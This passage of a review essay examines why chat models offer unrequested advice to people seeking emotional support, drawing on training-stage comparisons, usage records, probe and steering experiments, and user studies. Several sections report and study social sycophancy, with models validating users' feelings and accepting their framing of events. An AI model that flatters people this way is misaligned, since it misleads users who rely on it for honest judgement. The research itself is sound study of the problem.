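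The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small model, on UltraChat, a collection of conversations written by ChatGPT. They then applied direct preference optimisation with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rather than a person judged the replies. They saved ten versions of the model during each stage and ran all of them on the support conversations.

They also tested published versions of Llama 7B that developers had trained on human preferences, including Bai and colleagues' data. These versions allow a comparison starting from the base model. One was trained with direct preference optimisation and another with the classic method, which uses a reward model. The table gives the percentage of support messages with each label.

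| Model | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarification questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, base | 15.6 | 15.3 | 3.0 |
| Llama 7B, fine-tuned | 15.2 | 16.7 | 2.2 |
| Llama 7B, direct preference optimisation | 11.2 | 16.1 | 2.1 |
| Llama 7B, classic preference optimisation | 12.1 | 14.1 | 2.6 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 20.0 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Mistral 7B, direct preference optimisation | 16.0 | 19.1 | 0.9 |

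Fine-tuning hardly changed how often Llama asked follow-up questions, but direct preference optimisation then cut the rate by four percentage points in both the Llama and Mistral families. The classic method cut it by about three. These drops are modest, and for Mistral the margins of error before and after overlap. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because the drops appeared with two models, two methods, and preferences from both people and an AI.

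In the Mistral pair, however, acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1% after preference optimisation. Each message received at most one label, so adding the columns gives the share of Mistral's messages with any grounding act, which rose from 32.6% to 36.0%. The paper's claim in its abstract that training on preference data reduced grounding acts therefore holds for Llama but not for this pair.

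Mistral's timing did get worse. As preference optimisation continued, the model agreed less with the human helpers about when to use each act, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. Agreement showed no trend during fine-tuning. Shaikh and colleagues had started preference optimisation from the fine-tuned version with the best agreement, so some decline might have followed by chance, but a decline that continued across ten versions is harder to explain that way.

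The training data are a likely reason the models came to ask fewer questions. In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. If both groups are the same size, about 43% of the replies with a question were preferred. This preference against questions is mild, like the one in the illustration above, but the data cover messages on every subject, and many of them probably didn't need a question. The fine-tuning data already had few examples of questions, since the assistant asked one in only 11.8% of UltraChat's conversations.

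The measured fall of four points was also much smaller than the illustration would suggest, and far short of a fixed habit. The preference against questions may have been weaker in emotional conversations, or the training may have kept the models close to where they started.

About three quarters of the final gap between Llama and the human helpers existed before any of this training. The base model asked follow-up questions 12.3 percentage points less often than the helpers, and the version trained with direct preference optimisation asked them 16.7 points less often. However, a base model may simply be poor at playing a supporter, and Shaikh and colleagues didn't report whether it gave advice instead of asking.

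### A prompt that produced too many questions

Shaikh and colleagues also tried to close the gap by prompting, without training. They told GPT-3.5 to ask clarification questions when it needed to check its understanding, to ask follow-up questions, and to acknowledge what the person said. They also told it to do this like a trained therapist and not to overdo it.

Despite the warning, follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of messages, about one and a half times the human rate. The model could evidently ask questions but rarely did so by default. Similarly, Chiu and colleagues found that one instruction cut GPT-4's problem-solving almost by half.

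Shaikh and colleagues describe the improvement in timing as minimal and conclude that prompting alone is unlikely to fix the problem. Their figures for follow-up questions are more encouraging. The kappa with the human helpers rose from 0.12 to 0.26, more than halfway to the 0.36 that the counsellors achieved. For clarification questions, it stayed at about zero. The prompt also made the model ask questions so often that a person in distress might have felt interviewed.

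### Unrequested advice in OLMo-2

Ariel and Laban measured the other side of the problem by running three published versions of OLMo-2 7B on their benchmark and having two AI judges score the replies. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each version made the relevant mistake.

| Mistake | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving when the person wanted empathy | 91.4% | 31.4% | 34.3% |
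| Comfort when the person needed practical help | 52.3% | 52.3% | 13.8% |

The first row shows reverse displacement. Almost all of the fall came during fine-tuning, with no clear change during preference optimisation. If preference optimisation were the main source of unrequested advice, the rate should have risen noticeably at that stage, but it rose by only 2.9 points, or one scenario out of 35.

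Ariel and Laban warn that base models often continue a message instead of answering it, or write something incoherent. The judges marked such text as a failure to give empathy, so it counted as reverse displacement even when it offered no solution. The fall in reverse displacement during fine-tuning therefore isn't evidence that the base model was inclined to give advice.

Results from Qwen 2.5 7B support this explanation. Its base version had a reverse displacement rate of 42.9%, less than half of OLMo-2's, and its finished version had a rate of 34.3%, the same as OLMo-2's. Qwen's drop was small enough to be due to chance. Because the rates differed so much between the base models and were identical after training, the comparison suggests that OLMo-2's starting rate mostly reflects its difficulty in holding a conversation.

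The flat result after fine-tuning is easier to interpret because the model could answer messages by then, but it is based on very few scenarios. A rate of 12 out of 35 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 51%, so a moderate increase could have gone unnoticed. Ariel and Laban also scored 197 replies from all their saved models by hand, but they don't report the empathy scenarios separately.

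Preference optimisation greatly reduced the opposite fault, which is offering comfort in place of practical help. The share of scenarios where OLMo-2 did this fell from 52.3% to 13.8%, as one would expect if raters reward useful content. This was an improvement because the people in those scenarios needed an answer. The training did not clearly make the model more intrusive in scenarios where practical help was the wrong response.

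These results are compatible with those of Shaikh and colleagues. A model may ask slightly fewer questions after preference optimisation without offering a plan to more of the people who only want to be heard. Shaikh and colleagues also tested replies in the middle of conversations and told the model what role to play, while Ariel and Laban collected a single reply with no instructions. The two studies used different models and training data as well.

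### Which explanations survive

Pretraining remains a plausible cause of the lack of questions, because Llama's replies contained few before assistant training. The case that pretraining causes unrequested advice is much weaker. OLMo-2's base version provides no useful evidence, and neither study counted advice separately from other failures in base models' replies.

Pretraining also doesn't determine what a finished model will do. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model, then trained R1 further to reason through problems. Human raters scored both models' replies to Ariel and Laban's 35 empathy scenarios. V3 had a reverse displacement rate of 22.9%, and R1 had a rate of 0.0%. Later training was enough to keep whatever the base model had learned about advice from appearing on this test, but the comparison doesn't show which part of that training made the difference.

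These results count against the idea that fine-tuning creates the habit. Llama asked follow-up questions at almost the same rate before and after fine-tuning, Mistral's timing showed no trend, and OLMo-2's reverse displacement fell. It is still reasonable to think that fine-tuning could have taught the models to ask more questions but didn't, because its examples contained so few. The results might differ with examples from good supporters, or with data in which every message gets a finished answer.

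Of the proposed explanations, raters' preferences have the strongest direct evidence, but only for a limited effect. Preference optimisation reduced follow-up questions in both model families that Shaikh and colleagues tested, and the preferred replies in their data contained fewer questions. Neither study shows that preference optimisation increased unrequested advice. The studies also don't establish whether reply length explains the drop in questions, because nobody trained one model on preferences for long replies and another on preferences for short ones.

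These comparisons do not test whether single-reply rewards cause this behaviour, because every preference-trained model that Shaikh and colleagues examined had learned from judgements of single replies. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, trained InstructGPT by giving it one message, having the reward model score its reply, and ending the exercise there. Shaikh and colleagues make a good argument that raters judging single replies will favour whatever is immediately relevant to the message, which puts questions at a disadvantage. Only training that rewards whole conversations, or emotional effects, could show how much this limitation matters.

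All the models compared stage by stage were small, with about seven billion parameters. Larger models may respond differently, and developers have since added further stages, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Outsiders can't compare training stages in the closed models that most people use. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 gives less unrequested advice than GPT-4o did, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI achieved this with different raters, better examples, a larger model or an instruction telling the model to listen.

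## What users ask for and what models assume they want

Besides training, another possible cause of unwanted advice is that the model misjudges what the person wants and treats a message about a loss as a request for a plan. Testing this explanation requires knowing what people ask chatbots for and what models assume they want.

### What the usage records count

Only developers hold large records of ordinary conversations, and they sort them with software so that staff don't read private messages. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used an automated tool to search about 4.5 million conversations for "affective" ones, meaning personal exchanges prompted by emotional or psychological needs. These made up 2.9% of the total, and most of them concerned interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of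 all conversations.

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. The study drew on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Advice about relationships and feelings, together with personal reflection, made up 1.9%, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. The researchers also sorted messages by purpose, classifying 49% as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

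Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a classifier to find conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It found about 38,000 among 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, or roughly 6%. Health and wellness made up 27% of the 38,000, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

| Records | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
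| Claude, 2025 study | Personal exchanges arising from emotional or psychological needs | 2.9% |
| Claude, 2026 study | Questions about what to do in one's own life | about 6% |
| ChatGPT, 2025 study | Relationships, feelings and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| ChatGPT, 2025 study | Messages that express something without asking for anything | 11% |

The two Claude figures don't show that personal use doubled, because the later study counted questions about money and medication that the earlier one would have left out. Studies that kept one definition give better evidence of a trend. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's analysis of 100,000 anonymised conversations, the share of work-related messages on consumer accounts fell steadily between July 2024 and December 2025. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about using ChatGPT for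 emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of posts on that Reddit forum in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. But personal use includes recipes, and forum posts reflect what people like to discuss, so neither figure measures how many users want comfort.

### What the records leave out

Anthropic's 2026 study included only people who asked for advice, using a classifier to find questions such as "Should I…?" and "What do I do about…?" The message about the silent sister contains no such question, so the classifier would probably have missed it. The study therefore can't show that people who bring their troubles to Claude mostly want solutions.

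The ChatGPT categories are similarly hard to apply. OpenAI's later Signals reports define "asking" messages as ones that seek information or advice, including for decisions in a person's private life, and "expressing" messages as ones that convey views or feelings without wanting information or action. The sister message fits "expressing" if the person wanted company and "asking" if they hoped for an idea about Sunday. A classifier has to choose between them using only the three sentences the chatbot had.

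Some people's emotional needs come up while they are doing something else. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that support often grows out of a shared task, when someone who came for help with writing or planning gets a reply that validates their feelings or suggests a way to cope. If the person with the sister had asked Claude to draft the birthday card, Anthropic's 2025 study might not have counted the conversation, because it excluded those focused on creating content, such as blog posts.

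Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns outside researchers against trusting such categories too far, because the tool asks Claude a fixed set of questions about every conversation, and Claude will answer even when the conversation offers nothing to base an answer on. The original accuracy check covered only the topics of conversations, not judgements about a user's emotional state, which matter most here.

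The most relevant result so far comes from a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), in which an Oxford laboratory examined roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to seem satisfied when Claude simply helped. These early findings don't show whether Claude's behavior caused these reactions. A cheerful user may draw out a warmer reply, and someone with an easy request is easier to satisfy.

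People's messages also became slightly more positive during supportive conversations in the 2025 study. But Anthropic points out that people tend to describe a problem first and discuss it in more neutral language later, which would produce the same pattern even if the replies had no effect.

### Why people turn to a chatbot

Interviews can reveal reasons that people don't type into a chat. *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* (Vecchione, 2025) describes the first round of interviews in a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support. Some had turned to one during a panic attack at two in the morning, when no friend was awake. Others were bored, lonely or worn down by daily stress. Some couldn't afford a therapist or didn't trust one, while others used a chatbot alongside therapy.

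Shame came up often. One person didn't want to be "the friend who's always complaining", and a similar worry about burdening others appeared in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues. Another compared using a chatbot to shining a flashlight on their emotions, and therapy to turning on all the lights.

These reasons call for different replies. Someone in a panic may want to know what to do for the next ten minutes. Several people described their chatbot use as a kind of journaling, and someone writing a journal doesn't want a list of suggestions. They may not want many questions either, since part of the appeal was that nobody would react. The interviews don't measure how common each reason is, but they show that some people seeking "emotional support" would be annoyed by the reply that others want.

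### Asking models what they assume

In the study that used the example of a friend asking "did I mess up", Cheng and colleagues asked models what they assumed a user was seeking, a method they call *verbalized assumptions*. They wanted to explain social sycophancy rather than advice, but if a model misreads what people want, its answers should show that in either case.

In the open-ended version, the researchers showed a model someone's message and asked for its three most likely "mental models" of that person, each with a probability. One message was from someone who felt left out because a friend hadn't invited them to her wedding. Llama 3.3 70B assigned a probability of 0.5 to the writer being hurt and seeking validation, 0.3 to the writer being confused and wanting an explanation, and 0.2 to the writer being angry and wanting empathy.

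The researchers did this with 500 messages from each of six collections. Three concerned personal matters: requests for advice, Reddit posts by people other users had judged to be in the wrong, and messages about conflicts. The others contained trivia questions, questions based on false beliefs about cancer, and ordinary chatbot conversations. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' assumptions about the personal collections. It appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's assumptions about the Reddit posts and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

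A structured version asked for scores from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions. Five were about the support the person wanted:

- emotional support
- company
- a sense of belonging
- information and guidance
- practical help

The other four were whether the person was seeking validation, was seeking objectivity, was right, and knew more about the situation than the model did. When someone wrote that their boyfriend had deleted all their photos, GPT-4o scored emotional support at 0.85 and validation at 0.8.

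These models' stated assumptions about what upset people wanted leaned towards comfort, so on the whole the models did not mistake them for people who wanted a plan. Misreading users is therefore a poor explanation for too much advice, and would better explain too much reassurance.

The models' assumptions were plausible but far from certain. Human annotators chose the best of a model's first, fifth and tenth guesses about a person. They picked the first guess more than 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, but only GPT-4o and Gemini clearly beat chance. On the structured scores, the best models ranked a message that annotators scored high on an assumption above one they scored low about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

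When a model had to state its assumptions before replying, its reply could become more sycophantic than usual. The question may therefore partly shape the assumptions a model states, so they may not be the ones that would have guided an ordinary reply.

### Looking for assumptions inside the model

To get round that problem, Cheng and colleagues looked at the model's internal activity. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over a whole message and trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts an assumption score from the average:

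predicted score = v · h + b.

h is the averaged list, v is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the results. Training adjusts v and b so that the predictions come close to the scores a model had given the same messages.

The researchers trained probes on 8,000 messages, used 2,000 more to choose the best layer, and tested the probes on about 2,500 others. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes explained 64% of the variation in scores on average, and 91% for emotional support. This is strong evidence that the model's internal activity distinguishes messages that sound like appeals for support from other messages, but weaker evidence that the activity represents an assumption about the person, because the probes could be picking up words such as "hurt" and "lonely".

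The weights can also serve as a control. Since v marks the direction in which the predicted score rises, adding some of it while the model writes should make the model behave as if the assumption were stronger:

steered h = h + αv.

A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it. The researchers tried nine values from −4 to 4 and had another model rate the replies from 1 to 5 for three kinds of sycophancy: validating the user's feelings, being vague, and accepting the user's framing of events.

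Strengthening the model's assumption that the user wanted emotional support increased validation, while strengthening its assumption that the user wanted guidance or practical help reduced it. A stronger assumption that the user wanted guidance also slightly reduced acceptance of the user's framing. Contrary to expectation, making the model assume that the user wanted objectivity produced vaguer replies, perhaps because a neutral tone is also less direct.

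Steering a model's assumptions lowered the quality of its replies by at most about 10%, as scored by a reward model, while steering directly against sycophancy lowered it by more than 50% in the worst case. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that messages lead to sycophantic replies through the assumptions the model makes, although they accept that some other, correlated feature could be responsible.

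The steering experiment supports a link between what a model assumes a user wants and the comfort it offers. It is unknown whether these assumptions also affect advice, because nobody counted the suggestions in the steered replies. A model steered to assume that someone wants guidance might offer more steps, or the same number with less sympathy.

### What people expect from an AI

The study's survey offers some support for problem-solving replies. On the 48 statements that sought reassurance indirectly, 58% of crowdworkers' answers expected comfort or reassurance from an AI, compared with 94% from a person. The gap was smaller on 50 of the Reddit posts, at 54% for an AI and 68% for a person. The remaining answers were for "informational" support, which covered objective advice, analysis and guidance.

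The two groups had read differently worded questions, but a further task largely avoided this problem. Annotators judged what the writer of a text wanted, and the researchers described the text as either "a message" or "a user message to an AI". Annotators again expected more guidance and practical help from the AI, this time across all six collections. The gap is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

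If people bring a problem to a chatbot because they want something a friend wouldn't give them, a reply that would be cold from a friend may be suitable from a chatbot. In that case, models should offer more information than human supporters do, and comparing them with counsellors or friends makes their advice look worse than it is. But models may carry over a friend's habit of comforting because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, they learn largely from text that people wrote for other people.

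This defence is limited, because most answers in the AI condition still favoured comfort or reassurance. The "informational" category also combined kinds of response that need to be distinguished here. Someone who asks a Reddit forum whether they were in the wrong wants a verdict, and a list of ways to repair the friendship doesn't supply one. A wish for an objective answer is a reason to be frank, but it isn't alone a reason to suggest steps.

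People may also expect information from chatbots because chatbots have usually given them information. Cheng and colleagues note that what people expect may differ from what they would prefer. Someone who has only received tips from a chatbot could reasonably expect more tips while hoping for something else.

The messages also don't cover everything that people bring. The Reddit posts end in a request for judgement, the 48 statements all contain an unstated wish for reassurance, and the largest personal collection consists of requests for advice. A person who writes "I found his reading glasses in the car today" three weeks after a funeral hasn't asked for anything. There is no fact to supply and no conduct to judge, so the preference for objective answers may shrink or vanish. People who are venting may not want an answer at all. The collection of conflict messages includes some without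 a question, like the one about the wedding, but the collection isn't about bereavement, and the main survey didn't use it.

### When a model's assumption and its reply come apart

If a model's assumptions about its users drive its replies, changing those assumptions should change how it treats users in the matching direction. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) tested this by training copies of one model, Qwen3-32B, on four sets of invented documents about people who use AI. The sets described the same tasks in the same settings and differed only in whether most users wanted to help others, exploit others, get ahead by fair means, or just finish the task.

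Kumar and colleagues then gave the models 300 requests for advice and used Cheng and colleagues' method to identify what the models assumed users wanted. The copy trained on text about exploitative users was more likely to assume that people wanted validation and less likely to assume that they wanted objectivity. Yet it was the least sycophantic on all three measures, whereas the earlier findings implied it would be the most. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the equivalent copy again scored lowest for validation and for accepting the user's framing.

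A likely reason is that "wants validation" can mean more than one thing. The exploitative-user copy described one person as using their request "as a tool for emotional leverage", while the original model described the same person as looking for balance or fairness. Words about manipulation, deception or advantage appeared in 36% of the exploitative-user copy's descriptions of users, compared with 8% or less for the other copies. A model has reason to give validation if it interprets the user as hurt, but to hold back if it interprets the user as angling for validation.

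In a game about money, copies of the model also acted differently despite holding similar beliefs. Each copy had $10 and could send some or all of it to another player. The amount sent tripled, and the other player could then return a share. When the other player was an AI user who had been generous ten times in a row, copies trained on helpful users sent about $8.60, while copies trained on exploitative users sent $3.70. But when asked how much would come back if they sent everything, both groups gave nearly the same answer, around $15.

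Assumptions about users still matter, since changing only the account of users in the training documents changed the models' behaviour a great deal. But the documents about exploitation also raised the model's scores on scales for traits such as manipulativeness, so its lack of sycophancy may partly reflect a general hardening of its character. The experiment also shows that a model's behaviour can't be inferred from its stated assumption alone. A model could infer that a grieving person wants emotional support and still send a plan, because it treats a plan as a form of support.

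The experiment on advice requests rated only sycophancy. A natural way to look for extra problem-solving would be to count the suggestions from the copy that had learned that users just want to finish their tasks.

### Empathy by default, exploration less so

Researchers can also leave aside what a model assumes and examine which ways of replying it adopts without being told to. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) did this in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Seventeen of the traits describe how a clinician might respond to a patient.

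For each trait, the researchers instructed a model to show it in some replies and avoid it in others. They averaged the model's internal activity over each group and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is a *persona vector*, a direction that separates replies with the trait from replies without it. Adding the vector while the model writes should strengthen the trait, as in the steering experiment above. A judging model scored the trait from 0 to 100 in replies written with no vector added and with increasing amounts of it.

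Zeng and colleagues called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and the strongest steering added no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if it started below 70 and steering raised it by at least 10. A few traits fit neither definition, usually because steering barely changed their scores.

Three of the clinician traits relate directly to problem-solving replies. A *directive stance* means giving advice and action steps instead of exploring the problem together. *Premature reassurance* means soothing someone before finding out about their situation. An *exploratory stance* means asking open questions and tolerating uncertainty. None of these three traits was natural in either model, though empathy was natural in both.

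That apparently good news about advice is hard to reconcile with the transcripts, in which models often offered solutions. The cut-off explains some of the difference, because a trait that scores 60 counts as absent by default even though it may show in many replies. The definition of a directive stance also requires advice to replace exploration. The two models are newer than those in the therapy transcripts, and the researchers wrote different test questions for each trait. One test of the directive stance came from a person who couldn't concentrate and asked whether it might be ADHD or anxiety, a question that needs an explanation more than a list of steps.

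A reply can also offer both empathy and advice. The judge scored one trait at a time, so a reply that named someone's pain and then listed five coping strategies could score well on empathy. Gueorguieva and colleagues found this pattern in replies to Reddit posts.

A psychologist who hadn't seen the scores marked seven of the seventeen traits as desirable. Six of them were natural in both models. The exception was the exploratory stance, which the psychologist wanted only in moderation. The models had evidently learned to sound understanding more than they had learned to find things out.

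These results rest on two fairly small models, one psychologist and single replies, and gpt-oss-20b judged its own output as well as the other model's. Still, the lack of exploration agrees with the low rates of follow-up questions that Shaikh and colleagues measured with a different method.

### Misreading the person or not asking

In the therapy transcripts, GPT-4 reflected painful feelings as often as good therapists did but offered far more solutions. In Cheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4o assumed that people in conflicts wanted support and validation. On this evidence, the models often recognise the feeling but go wrong in choosing a reply, because they don't check what the person wants done about it.

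Better guessing would help less than it seems, because the message often doesn't contain the answer. The survey figures give a rough idea of how much a question is worth. Suppose that a listener must guess whether someone wants comfort or information, and that the survey percentages hold for each of the 48 statements. A friend who always guesses comfort is wrong 6% of the time. An AI that does the same is wrong 42% of the time. If a wrong guess costs one unit and a question costs c, asking first pays whenever

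c < chance that the best guess is wrong.

A friend should ask what someone wants only if asking does less than 6% as much harm as a bad reply. For an AI the threshold is 42%, seven times as high, because people go to AIs for more varied reasons and the same words are therefore much weaker evidence of what they want.

This calculation is crude. People often want both information and comfort, and a mixed reply can serve them tolerably. The 42% may also combine statements that almost everyone read as requests for information with others that almost everyone read as appeals for comfort, and a model that could tell those apart would have less need to ask. Questions are also more of a burden in some situations. Someone having a panic attack at two in the morning shouldn't have to explain what kind of reply they want before getting help. But when nothing is urgent and the wording fits either wish,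 as in the message about the sister, giving advice without asking is the more likely mistake.

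## Experiments with people who receive AI replies

A chatbot can misjudge what someone wants without harming them, so researchers have to give people AI replies and record how they react to find out whether unrequested advice hurts them. Most who have done this have found that people like the replies, often more than replies from other people.

### High ratings for empathy

In *AI-Generated Empathy*, Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) reviewed experiments in which people rated how empathic AI and human replies were. All 19 effects they pooled favoured AI, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, as Gueorguieva and colleagues report. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated more empathic than a randomly chosen human reply about 65% of the time.

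Advice evidently doesn't stop people from finding a reply empathic. Gueorguieva and colleagues asked readers to rate the empathy of the replies in their first comparison, most of which contained advice. The three models' replies averaged 4.14 to 4.20, and the human writers' averaged 3.71. This doesn't show that advice raised the ratings, because people and models both gave it so often. The professional advisers recruited by Kumar, Chahal and colleagues also ranked the models' replies above Reddit comments for warmth.

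Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, found that recipients felt more heard by messages from AI than by messages from humans. In a follow-up study, outside raters judged that the AI was better at keeping to emotional support and avoided the excessive practical suggestions that can make people feel less heard. In this comparison, then, the humans were more inclined to offer practical solutions.

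That finding seems to contradict the therapy transcripts, in which every model offered more solutions than the therapists did. Both findings could be right, because therapists learn to hold back their suggestions and most people who write a supportive message have had no such training.

### Knowing that the reply came from an AI

People in Yin and colleagues' experiment felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht point out in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) that recipients felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the labels were accurate; the label removed the AI's advantage but did not reverse it.

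In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, participants had a whole counselling session with the same chatbot, but some believed it was a person. Those who believed this rated its support at 7.12 on average, compared with 6.34 among those who knew it was an AI, a gap of about half a standard deviation.

Advice about relationships may be an exception. In the first experiment of *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated AI-written relationship advice above human-written advice for overall quality, understanding and concern, regardless of how it was labelled. The AI label didn't lower ratings of emotional empathy either, so this experiment doesn't support the idea that people object to an AI's sympathy but not to its advice.

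These preferences also don't show whom people want to talk to. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants chose a human even though they rated AI's empathy higher.

### Ratings by onlookers

Many of the ratings come from people who were not in distress. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) pooled studies whose raters included medical students and people standing in for patients. Most of these studies measured empathy with a single question.

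Onlookers can judge whether a reply sounds kind, but they struggle to notice when it tries to solve the problem too soon. An onlooker may think that suggesting the birthday card is thoughtful because, like the model, they don't know about the shouting beside the grave.

Testing only a single reply makes the problem even harder to see, because the conversation ends before the person can object. People may rate a message highly even if the conversation would go wrong two messages later.

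### Suggestions that improved people's mood

The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies with 1,233 participants that provide the most favourable evidence for practical suggestions. The researchers compared messages by ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with messages by people, all responding to everyday situations such as missing out on a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house.

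Specific suggestions improved people's emotional state whether a human or an AI had written them. Adding or removing a statement such as "I totally understand why you feel sad" did not change how helpful the messages were. AI messages seemed more supportive than human ones in situations involving anger and fear, and worked equally well for sadness.

This counts against the idea that upset people need acknowledgement, not suggestions. But the researchers' category of "actionable support" is broader than problem-solving. It includes breathing techniques and step-by-step ways to reframe a thought, which change how someone feels rather than the situation they are in. Reframing is closer to the new perspective that helped Nils and Rimé's participants than to a plan for the sister's birthday. The everyday situations were also fully described, so a supporter had little reason to ask questions first.

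Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues found some evidence for the other side. After their participants had practised supporting a simulated person, independent raters compared pairs of conversations. The raters tended to find a conversation more empathic if it had scored better on the study's six measures, one of which was avoiding unrequested advice. The other five included asking for more detail and validating feelings, so advice may not have affected the raters' judgments. The raters were also judging conversations they had not taken part in.

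### People who chose an AI listener and people who didn't

Outside the laboratory, people usually choose whether to tell their troubles to an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether that choice affects how people experience the conversation. In two experiments, participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, told them which it was, and gave them five minutes to exchange text messages.

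One experiment used GPT-4o in 2025 and the other used Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Together they produced 944 conversations for analysis. About two thirds of participants said they would prefer the AI to a stranger, though a friend or therapist might have been a more popular alternative.

People who wanted an AI and got one were the most satisfied. On a seven-point scale, their satisfaction was 1.22 points higher than that of people who had wanted an AI but talked to a human, and 1.30 points higher than that of people who had wanted a human and got one. They also reported more empathy than those two groups, by 0.72 and 0.78 points respectively.

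Participants who wanted a human but got the AI didn't rate its empathy significantly higher than the other groups rated a human's. They didn't find the AI worse either, and they were about half a point more satisfied than people who talked to humans. The title's "only when chosen" therefore means that the AI had a clear advantage over humans only among people who chose it, not that it failed with everyone else.

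The AI showed both groups the same amount of empathy, according to a model that scored the conversations. The difference apparently lay in how people received the replies. If so, part of the AI advantage in earlier experiments may come from participants who already liked the idea of talking to an AI. Most chatbot users chose to talk to an AI, so the high ratings may apply to them, but less so to someone who turned to a chatbot because no friend was available.

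Shi and colleagues told the AI to listen, so these experiments don't show how people react to a default assistant. They asked it for warm validation and open questions where appropriate, in messages of at most three or four sentences, and gave the human listeners matching instructions. An AI that replied with a numbered plan might have lost its advantage, or kept it among people who wanted a plan.

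### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

Shi and colleagues also ran a study with OpenAI, which gave them access to users' conversations. They asked participants to talk to GPT-4o in ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some discussed personal topics, some non-personal ones, and some whatever they liked. The table shows the share who named an AI or a human as a preferred partner for discussing personal issues, before and after the 28 days. Participants could name both.

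| Assigned topic | Preferred an AI | Preferred a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Participants' preferences shifted towards AI when the conversations became personal, and barely changed otherwise. The analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and it measures their stated preferences, not whom they later confided in.

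Participants whose ChatGPT conversations contained more validation, affection and empathy were more likely to prefer AI afterwards. This is only an association, since people who opened up more would also have received more sympathy. But if sympathetic replies do draw people away from friends, they could do harm that a list of tips doesn't, so emotional support isn't necessarily safer than advice. The researchers couldn't compare the two because none of the 13 behaviours they counted was advice.

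### What happened after people got advice

Advice generally does harm only when people act on it, and they often do. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. Two of the researchers had ties to Limbic AI, a mental-health technology company.

The trial enrolled 2,302 people, chosen to be representative of the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to give advice. A control group talked to it about hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed its advice.

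The control group's figure was 59.5%. Luettgau and colleagues' only instruction to the model for this group was to keep the conversations on hobbies or interests, but it still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. A general-purpose model evidently gives advice by default, even when nothing is wrong.

People were no more cautious when more was at stake. Among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice, and the advice's likely consequences made no clear difference to whether people followed it. These figures are all self-reported, and some participants may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

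Luettgau and colleagues detected no lasting benefit from the advice. They combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the change in score was 0.09 points worse in the advice group than in the control group. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In every group, about 6% to 8% of participants had moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety.

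These results don't show that advice lowers people's mood, because the groups differed in what they talked about as well as in how much advice they got. Talking about a failing relationship for twenty minutes could easily leave people in a worse mood than talking about gardening. A fairer control group would have discussed the same kinds of problem with a model that only listened.

### Two comparisons within the advice group

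Luettgau and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to give some participants advice they could act on and others general advice. The type of advice had no detectable effect on whether participants followed it or on their well-being.

The instruction hardly changed how much advice the model gave. It raised the density of advice by 0.02 on the researchers' scale, while the gap between the advice and hobby conversations was 0.52. The trial therefore couldn't show what a large change in the amount of advice would do, including whether it would cause harm.

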